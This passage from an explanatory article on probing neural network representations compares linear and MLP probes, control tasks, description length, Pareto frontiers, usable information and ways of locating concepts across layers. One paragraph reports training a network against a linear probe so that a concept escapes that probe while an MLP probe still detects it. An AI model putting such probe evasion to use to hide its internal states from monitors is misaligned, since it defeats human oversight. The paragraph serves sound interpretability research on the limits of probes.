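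The 2022 result still stands. Li and colleagues also used their MLP probes to edit the activations, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network did use what the probes had found. The later work changed the description of how the network represents the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained a wider range of models on the game, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they represent the board.

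### Circles and a planted feature

Relabelling doesn't always reduce a concept to one direction. Suppose a layer stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with day $k$ at

$$h = \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

This circular layout suits a quantity that repeats, because Sunday is next to Monday. No single direction gives the number of the day, since a number that rises steadily around the circle must drop back somewhere. But a linear probe with one weight vector per day can identify all seven days, because a straight line can separate each point from the other six.

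A straight line can also separate the weekend from the working week. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because other days lie between them on the circle. A quadratic probe fails too, since its boundary can cross the circle at most four times and this grouping needs six crossings. An MLP probe with enough hidden units would succeed, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model has a concept of "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because the model stores the day and the probe itself learns which three days belong to the group.

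A network can also store a concept in a form that only nonlinear probes can read. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, built such a case into a 2026 puzzle about a small text classifier. The classifier detects eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food, a person or a country, each with over 95% accuracy. Logistic regression on one of its hidden layers, which has 64 neurons, detects seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country" it scores 0.487, about the same as guessing, while an MLP probe scores 0.987.

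One solver worked out the encoding with a quadratic probe. The probe reached 0.973 on activations compressed to eight dimensions, and one eigenvector of its matrix $A$ accounted for most of the score. This eigenvector nearly matched the direction of the linear probe for food (cosine similarity 0.87). The sign of an activation's projection onto the food direction shows whether the sentence mentions food, and its size shows whether the sentence mentions a country. Sentences about countries lie near zero and the others lie on both sides, so any weighted sum mixes them up. The squared projection alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

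Here the probe probably wasn't building the concept from simpler ones, because no AND, OR or XOR of two other labels matched "country" better than chance. The classifier also computes its answer about countries from this layer, so its later layers must decode the same pattern. A planted feature shows that a network can use such an encoding, but it doesn't show that language models often do.

The solver also trained a new network adversarially against a linear probe, rewarding the network when the probe failed. The linear probe's AUROC for "country" fell to 0.519, while an MLP probe still reached 0.974. Training a model to evade a linear probe may therefore hide a concept from the probe without removing it.

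### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify which word produced an activation can output the tag paired with that word in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

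For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often each of the 45 tags occurs in real text. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, because no probe could predict tags on new text if each occurrence got a new one. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

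Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. For the first of those layers, they obtained these results (in %, with selectivity in percentage points):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
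| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped with memorising rather than tagging. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that probes with hundreds of hidden units are much larger than this task requires. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also made MLP probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably do so.

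The choice was less clear for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the MLP probe was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one, so its selectivity was −0.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang thought that the bilinear probe probably could not extract some information about sentence structure. They suggested that in such cases a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP probe and limit what it computes itself.

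Hewitt and Liang also found an error that may come from a probe combining simpler features. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the MLP probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two.

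Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. A linear probe tagged words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). An MLP probe produced the same pattern. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the embeddings, which makes it easier for probes to identify the word and use it to predict the tag. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore come from easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

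A comparison with an untrained network supports this view. Linear probes on its activations reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer, but their selectivity was only 20.6 points. The evidence is mixed for grammatical dependencies. The MLP probe was again more selective than the bilinear probe on the second layer, but slightly less selective on the first (6.2 points versus 6.7).

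However, selectivity doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the Othello case. To do well on a control task, a probe must memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs, whereas multiplying two signs takes only two hidden units. An MLP probe small enough to fail the control task could still multiply the signs. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that the probe isn't relying on a memorised word list, but weak evidence that the model has computed the concept.

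### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that predicts the labels well, she needs very few bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message length must also count the bits needed to communicate the probe.

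In the online code, Bob learns the probe as the message arrives. Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure and divide the data at points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

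$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov used eleven points, from 0.1% of the data to all of it.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 texts, half of them French, and a probe reaches 98% accuracy after 50 examples at one layer but only after 5,000 at another. Until then, it performs at chance, and each label takes 1 bit to encode. Afterwards, if the probe is well calibrated, each label takes 0.14 bits on average. The code is then about 1,460 bits long for the first layer and 5,710 for the second, although the final accuracies are equal.

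Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights whose exact values matter little. This code needs a special probe, whereas the online code works with any standard one. The two codes ranked the layers the same way.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

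| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but needs a much longer code to do so. With the variational code, the probe for random tags is also larger, because training removes hidden units that add more to the code length than they save. At layer 1, training kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones.

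Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), but another seed reversed the order (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings at layer 0. The code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, but accuracy was higher for them in only two.

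Description length therefore ranks layer 1 first, whereas selectivity ranks layer 2 first. Random tags are harder to learn from layer 2 by both methods, but the rankings differ because only selectivity subtracts the control result. The code for random tags is 5.4 times as long as the code for real tags at layer 1 and 6.2 times as long at layer 2, so comparing the code lengths this way also favours layer 2. Layer 1 is the better choice for a researcher who wants the layer from which tags are easiest to learn, and layer 2 is better for one who wants the layer where the probe can benefit least from word identity.

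Like selectivity, description length penalises memorisation much more than simple computation. Multiplying two signs is a simple rule that a probe can learn from few examples, so the description length stays low.

### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes a concept or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

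$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy on the true distribution of examples. The bound gets closer to the true value as the probe improves. They conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the representation.

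Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks, because selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and knowing a language involves memorising a lot, most obviously words. They thought the errors on names like "Environmental Systems" also supported their view, because a more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what the representation contains.

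They pointed out a consequence of their argument. If every word in every sentence produces a unique activation, then in principle someone could recover the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. It would also score the same on every layer from which the sentence is recoverable, so its scores could not be used to locate anything.

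Pimentel and colleagues found that real probes are far from perfect when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's vectors. But even after choosing the best of 50 MLP probes for each estimate, they extracted more information from BERT in only five of 11 languages. They attributed the shortfall to limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information. One candidate is usable information, the reduction in prediction loss that a given probe family can obtain.

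Pimentel and colleagues preferred a baseline that keeps the real labels and replaces the activation with something less informative, such as the word's identity. The difference in information then shows what the context adds. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the representation, as they do, and changing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, are equivalent controls, provided that the control is random.

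The argument for simple probes is that they look for information the rest of the network can use. Alain and Bengio justified linear probes by noting that a deep classifier must give its last layer something a linear classifier can read. Attention and MLP layers in a transformer also start by applying linear maps to the normalised residual stream, so a linear probe shows roughly what a single neuron could detect at the next step. But many neurons together can decode nonlinear patterns, as the later layers of the puzzle's classifier did, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the network can't use the concept.

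### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself, a more moderate position than Pimentel's argument for the strongest probe six months earlier. Maximising accuracy leads to the problem with perfect probes. Insisting on the simplest probes leads to an equally strange conclusion, that one-hot vectors represent grammar better than BERT does. A one-hot vector has a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else, so it encodes only the word's identity. The paper shows that very simple probes predict parts of speech better from one-hot vectors than from BERT's activations, because such probes can use little except that identity.

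Their alternative is to train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the result in one number, though they recommend always showing the frontier with it.

This requires a measure of complexity, and no single measure is correct. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Neither works for comparing probes with different architectures, so for MLP probes they measured how well each probe could fit shuffled labels on the training data. They also criticise description length, because a researcher can favour some probes over others by changing the assumptions about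 which weights are likely.

For part-of-speech tagging, the frontiers showed no advantage for BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText gave higher accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task, because looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language. They then tried dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also did best in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but scored slightly below fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

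The same plot can compare layers. If one layer's frontier is above another's at every level of complexity, the ranking doesn't depend on how powerful a probe the researcher allows. If the frontiers cross, a researcher who claims that one layer represents the concept better needs to specify the probe's complexity. Comparing only linear probes would miss the crossing, and would also assume that the concept lies in a flat subspace. *Pareto Probing* mentions a counterexample from earlier work on BERT, where a word's position in the sentence often lies along a spiral.

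### When a hidden layer adds nothing

Linear and nonlinear probes sometimes perform about equally well. Lee and colleagues (2026) compared L2-penalised logistic regression with an MLP probe that had 256 hidden units for detecting hallucinated answers, using the best layer in each case. The two probes' AUROC scores differed by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and both averaged 0.952.

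The strength of the penalty mattered far more than the hidden layer. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957. SAPLMA, an existing MLP-based detector, scored 0.919 on the same activations as the main comparison. So when two papers report different scores for linear and nonlinear probes, the difference may come from how well each group tuned its probe rather than from the form of the representation.

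Scores this close give little reason to believe that the MLP probe found a nonlinear signal that logistic regression missed. Both probes may still be combining simpler features, as in the red triangle example. The result applies only to paired examples, where the dataset supplies both the factual and the hallucinated answers. Lee and colleagues note that Liang and Wang (2025) found MLP probes better than linear ones at detecting hallucinations token by token in freely generated text, and they attribute this to the different setting. In a small test of their own, the mean-difference direction from paired examples scored only 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself, which is no better than chance.

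## How the choice of probe changes the ranking of layers

Logistic regression and an MLP probe detected hallucinated answers about equally well when each used its best layer, but those may have been different layers. Changing the probe family can change the layer profile, and two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same profile if they summarise it differently.

### Usable information

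Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a limited family of predictors can learn about a label from an input. For a probe family $\mathcal{G}$, an activation $h$ and a label $y$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{G}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal{G}}(y\mid h) = \inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g(y\mid h)\big].$$

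Here $g(y \mid h)$ is the probability that the probe $g$ gives to the correct label, so $H_{\mathcal{G}}(y\mid h)$ is the lowest average loss that the family can reach. $H_{\mathcal{G}}(y)$ is the lowest loss without the activation, when a probe must make the same prediction for every text. If half the texts are French, that loss is 1 bit. A well-calibrated probe that is right 98% of the time has a loss of 0.14 bits. If no probe in the family does better, the usable information is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits.

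A larger family of probes can always use at least as much information as a smaller one. With no limit on the family, usable information equals mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted probes to estimate.

Usable information can grow with depth, even though mutual information can't. Suppose $h_{k+1} = f(h_k)$, where $f$ is everything the next layer computes. A probe $g$ on layer $k+1$ makes the same predictions as the combined function $g(f(h_k))$ on layer $k$. If the probe family contains that combined function, layer $k$ has at least as much usable information as layer $k+1$. A linear family usually doesn't contain it, because $f$ isn't linear, so a linear probe may do better at layer $k+1$ than any linear probe could at layer $k$. An MLP probe large enough to imitate the layer, with enough training data, would do no better at later layers than at earlier ones. Real MLP probes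 are small and have limited data, so they can do better at later layers too.

The limit on mutual information applies to all of a layer's activations together, but many probes read only one token. Attention can bring information to that token from earlier ones. For the token at position $t$,

$$I\big(y;\, h_t^{(k+1)}\big) \le I\big(y;\, h_1^{(k)}, \dots, h_t^{(k)}\big),$$

but the left-hand side can be larger than $I(y; h_t^{(k)})$. If the word "table" is equally common in French and English text, even a perfect probe gets 0 bits about the language from its embedding, but it may get the full bit one layer later. A rising profile can therefore mean that a layer put information into a simpler form or that it moved information to the token. With a strong enough probe, the change of form would no longer raise the profile, but the move still would.

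### A reversal in two layers

Suppose that layer 1 stores two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the concept is whether they differ. Layer 2 keeps neither bit. It stores only an estimate of whether they differ, which is wrong 5% of the time. With unlimited training data, the two probe families give these results:

| Probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Usable bits, layer 1 | Usable bits, layer 2 |
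|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 100% | 95% | 1 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 95% | 0 | 0.71 |

At layer 1, the MLP probe compares the bits itself and is always right. Logistic regression can't do this because a straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. That would give an accuracy of 75%, but the logistic loss is lowest when the probe gives every input a probability of 50%. At layer 2, both probes read the estimate. Its errors leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so 0.71 bits are usable.

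The two probe families rank the layers in opposite orders. Both rankings are accurate, because layer 1 contains more information about the concept, while layer 2 contains it in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum. We know that layer 2 makes the comparison, so logistic regression better identifies where the concept forms. The scores alone don't establish this. They could be the same if layer 1 had already computed the concept and stored it in a nonlinear form, as BlueDot's text classifier did with "country", and layer 2 had converted it to a linear form with a few errors. In that case, the MLP probe would give the better answer.

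A complete reversal is probably uncommon in transformers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If layer 2 added its estimate and left $a$ and $b$ in place, the MLP probe would score 100% at both layers, while logistic regression would still rise from 50% to 95%. We should therefore more often expect the MLP probe's accuracy to vary less across layers than the linear probe's and to peak earlier. Even within one probe family, the ranking can depend on the measure. For example, ELMo's first layer ranked above its second on accuracy but below it on selectivity.

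### Linear and MLP profiles in trained models

The evidence from trained models is limited. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, found the same layer pattern with both families. Their prompts describe a viewer who turns on the spot several times and sees an object after most turns. The model must predict what the viewer sees at the end. They probed the last token of each instruction for the direction of the turn, its angle and the viewer's new orientation (one of four directions).

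Linear probes identified the direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the prompt states both. Orientation is harder because it depends on all the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model trained on images as well as text, linear probe accuracy for orientation rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes were more accurate, but their accuracy rose and fell over the same layers. Accuracy was also higher for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for LLaMA2-7B with both kinds of probe.

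Orientation is a good test because an MLP probe could in principle compute part of it itself. If an early layer stored the previous orientation and the latest turn separately, the MLP probe could add them and peak at an earlier layer than the linear probe. Apparently this didn't happen, so the early layers may not have had both at that token in a form the probe could combine. However, Yang and colleagues describe the agreement between the probes only in words, so the peaks could differ by a few layers.

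*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models trained on DNA sequences across 100 tasks, using logistic regression on their frozen embeddings, and reports that the ranking of the models is stable under nonlinear probes. This result may be relevant to the ranking of layers but doesn't settle whether that is stable too. Models differ in architecture, size and training data, so the gaps between them can be much larger than those between neighbouring layers of one model. A change of probe could therefore reorder the layers even if the ranking of models stays the same.

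The clearest difference between the families comes from Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, who trained small four-layer models on artificial tasks. One task is to keep track of bracket depth, the number of brackets that are open at each point in a sequence. Another is running parity, whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd. The models included transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a hidden state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang numbers the layers from L0 to L3 and compared the probes mainly at the layer where each model's answer becomes readable:

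| Task | Model and layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba, L3 | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Parity | Transformer, L3 | 99.93% | 99.95% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba, L1 | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer, L0 | 99.21% | 99.96% |

The MLP probe gained at most 0.75 percentage points at these layers, but at Mamba's L0 it gained 6.05 points on bracket depth, with a standard deviation of 2.11 across four training runs. Jiang suggests that early layers encode the depth partly in a nonlinear form, which deeper layers make linear. This resembles the example in which layer 2 adds its estimate to the stream. The increase from L0 to L1 is about 6 points larger with the linear probe than with the MLP probe, so more of the progress appears to happen at L1 when it is measured with the linear probe. But Jiang doesn't report a case where switching probes changes the order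 of two layers.

The small gaps at the other layers are weaker evidence that the probes agree than they seem. Jiang compared the families where a linear probe already scores over 99%, so the MLP probe had almost no room to improve. This comparison would not reveal a layer where only an MLP probe can detect the concept.

In these experiments, the layer profiles depended more on the concept than on the probe. Parity was hard to read from Mamba's early layers and almost perfectly readable from its last, while in the transformer it became gradually more readable. Bracket depth was as readable at the transformer's L0 as at any later layer, and became gradually more readable in Mamba. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that represents both counts, but no linear function of a count gives its parity. This may explain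 part of the difference, though Jiang leaves the cause open.

### Reducing a profile to one layer

Researchers often summarise a profile with a single layer, and the choice of summary can matter as much as the choice of probe. Suppose that a probe for a two-way concept scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 at layers 0 to 4. The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by accuracy:

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell},$$

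where $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. The same five scores give these answers:

| Summary | Layer |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 4 |
| First layer within 0.5 points of the highest score | 4 |
| First layer within 10 points of the highest score | 3 |
| Steepest rise from the previous layer | 3 |
| Centre of mass | 2.41 |
| Centre of mass after subtracting chance | 3.56 |

The uncorrected centre of mass is 2.41, closest to layer 2, even though probe accuracy is at chance in each of the first three layers. Each of those layers still contributes a weight of 0.5. If every score lies between 0.5 and 1, the centre of mass of a five-layer profile must fall between 1.57 and 2.43, so 2.41 is almost as late as it can be. Subtracting 0.5 from every score removes the contribution of chance accuracy and moves the centre to 3.56.

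Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used the uncorrected version. They trained linear probes to classify the second word of a pair as a synonym of the first, an antonym, a more general term, a more specific term, or unrelated. In Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the centre of mass was near the middle of the network for every relation, while the peak layers varied without a consistent order. They conclude that no layer is special for these relations and that most of the signal is in the middle layers.

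The evidence for the first conclusion is better than for the second. A completely flat profile also has its centre of mass in the middle, and these profiles were fairly flat, with the best layer only 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the average. Even a profile that rises steadily from 65% to 75% over 32 layers has its centre of mass at 0.51 of the network's depth. Subtracting the 20% accuracy of guessing among five classes moves it only to 0.52, so correcting for chance doesn't help much when a probe scores well at every layer. Diera and Scherp also calculated confidence intervals for the peak layer by resampling the test examples. Most were wide, which supports their view that no particular layer stands out.

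The highest probe score doesn't identify a single best layer when several layers tie. On bracket depth, probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture Jiang trained, so the "best layer" depended on how the software broke the tie. For Mamba, it was L2 in some training runs and L3 in others. Removing the probe's direction at L2 reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14%, while removing it at L3 had no effect on accuracy. Averaging the runs would make the model seem unstable, when the experiment had measured two different layers.

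To avoid this, Jiang uses the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the highest score. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model fine-tuned on bracket depth, this rule gave a layer between L6 and L10, depending on the training run, although the most accurate layer was L11. The rule is also sensitive to small differences. Jiang reports the small transformer's accuracy at L0 as 100% in the main text but as 99.21% in the comparison with MLP probes. If a deeper layer scores 100%, the rule selects L0 only with the first figure.

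The tolerance should depend on the size of the test set. With 1,000 independent test examples, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a tolerance of half a point would often separate layers by chance. Comparing layers by loss instead of accuracy can help, because loss falls as the probe gives the correct class a higher probability, even when accuracy stays the same. But if a probe can separate the classes perfectly at both layers, all the information is usable at both, and any difference in loss comes from the penalty or from stopping training early. It may then be more useful to compare the number of examples needed to learn the concept, which description length takes into account.

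### Layers that form a concept and layers that carry it

Even without ties, the layer with the highest score may only carry a concept that an earlier layer added to the residual stream. One remedy is to measure how much an activation adds to something the researcher already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) call this conditional probing, in a paper of the same name. For a baseline $B$, such as the word embeddings, the added usable information is

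$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(h \to y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid B, h).$$

The researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on both the baseline and the activation, then compares their losses. With word embeddings as the baseline, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that information about parts of speech was usable at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

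Conditional probing differs from scoring the activation and the baseline separately and subtracting. Suppose a concept has four equally likely values, which two bits can represent. The baseline embedding stores the first bit and the layer stores only the second. Each provides 1 usable bit, so subtracting would suggest that the layer adds nothing. A probe given both can identify all four values and gets 2 bits, so conditional probing correctly attributes 1 additional bit to the layer.

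A researcher can measure what a layer makes newly usable by taking the previous layer as the baseline, but the result still depends on the probe family. In the two-layer reversal, layer 2 adds 0.71 bits for a linear probe but nothing for an MLP probe, which could already read the concept perfectly from layer 1.

Researchers can also probe only what a layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the whole stream. Diera and Scherp probed the attention and MLP outputs separately and found word relations easier to read from the MLP outputs. This approach leaves out information that the stream carries forward from earlier layers, but a layer's output can still repeat information that was already there.

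In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) define the "belief layer" as the one where a probe's average score on positive examples, such as toxic sentences, rises most from one layer to the next. The layer's accuracy must also be within 2% to 8% of the highest accuracy. They prefer this layer to the most accurate one, which may only carry the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the belief layer was 14 for truthfulness and 22 for toxicity, although a linear probe could detect toxicity from the early layers onwards.

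A sharp rise in the score does not necessarily mean that a layer forms the concept. The score is the activation's projection onto a direction of length 1, so doubling every activation doubles the score without changing the accuracy. The score can also rise equally for both classes. If the average rises from 2 to 10 for positive examples and from 0 to 8 for negative examples, and the spread of the scores stays the same, the classes are no easier to separate. The definition also combines two linear probes, because Palit and colleagues calculated the score with the mean difference and the accuracy with a version of LDA.

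Their other results suggest that the model starts detecting toxicity much earlier than layer 22. They traced each probe score back through a simplified copy of the model that replaces the MLPs with sparse features similar to those of an SAE. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of what they could predict about the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The model may detect toxic words in the first layer and strengthen or refine the signal around layer 22.

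Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides the network into regions instead of choosing a single layer. The second version of the paper, which corrects and withdraws some claims in the first, measures separation at each layer as

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_1^{(\ell)} - \mu_0^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1^{(\ell)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0^{(\ell)}\big)}},$$

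the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. Doubling every activation leaves $S$ unchanged, which avoids one problem with the belief layer. Henry defines a concept's "velocity" as the change in a smoothed version of $S$ from one layer to the next. Positive velocity means that the classes are moving apart relative to their spread.

A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in $S$, bounded by the lowest points between that peak and its neighbours. Every layer belongs to a zone, so membership alone isn't evidence that a layer contributes to the concept. Henry scores each zone on prominence and width, and states that a zone doesn't show where a concept is computed.

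Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation between texts with different temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Where a concept had a shallow and a deep peak, the mean-difference directions at the two peaks were quite different, with average cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. The peaks may belong to separate features that happen to distinguish the same labelled texts, or to one direction that rotates gradually with depth. Henry doesn't decide between these explanations, but both make it harder to name a single layer where the concept forms.

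The number of zones also depends on how large a peak must be to count. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the minimum peak size from 10% to 0.5% of the highest separation raised the total for the seven concepts from seven zones to ten.

The separation measure also ignores correlations between neurons, as Henry acknowledges, so two layers with the same $S$ may not be equally readable. In the earlier example where neuron 2 carried no signal but helped LDA cancel noise, $S$ is 1.41. It would still be 1.41 if the neurons were uncorrelated, but the best linear probe's accuracy would fall from 95% to 84%.

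### Do concepts appear in a fixed order?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known study of which concepts come first in a network. It reported that BERT's layers roughly follow the traditional steps of language-processing software. Parts of speech came early, followed by sentence structure and then by tasks such as coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing).

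They used two summaries of depth. For the first, a probe learned how much weight to give each layer, and they calculated the centre of mass of those weights. For the second, they gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ at each step. The expected layer is then

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}.$$

If the scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 came from this procedure, the improvements would be 0.4 at layer 3 and 0.1 at layer 4, for an expected layer of 3.2. Accuracy at chance doesn't affect the expected layer, which is calculated only from the improvements.

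Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found no conclusive evidence that the layers divide up so neatly. Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities in these factors than in layer depth, so they doubted that depth best explains how BERT works.

Henry tested a similar idea on newer models, predicting that concepts would reach their main zones in a similar order in different architectures. The results in the first version of the paper seemed to confirm this. For each model, Henry compared the order of seven concepts with the consensus order using a rank correlation, $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The median $\tau$ across the 26 models was 0.473, and every value was positive.

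The second version doesn't reproduce this result. With 29 models, the median was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 12 models had negative values. Part of the change comes from how Henry chose each concept's main zone. The new analysis uses the zone with the highest overall score, which also increases with width. For the same models and concepts, choosing the zone with the tallest peak raises the median to 0.43, close to the original figure. Henry treats 0.05 as the main result and the prediction as unsupported, although a companion study of 17 concepts that used the tallest peak found a median of 0.404. Henry also withdraws the conclusion that a concept's zones match by depth across architectures, because testing that would require other methods.

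### Comparing two profiles

Researchers can directly compare how two probe families rank layers if they number and extract the layers in the same way. Henry calls the output of the first transformer block layer 0, while others use that number for the embeddings. Jiang points out that the usual code for extracting Pythia's activations applies a final normalisation only to the last entry. A Mamba block returns its new output and the earlier stream separately, so a researcher who saves only the stream gets activations from one layer too early. These differences could shift a profile by a layer, or change its value at the last layer, even when the probe stays the same.

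A rank correlation then compares the complete orders. Kendall's $\tau$, for example, counts the pairs of layers that both families put in the same order, $C$, and those that they put in opposite orders, $D$. For $n$ layers without ties,

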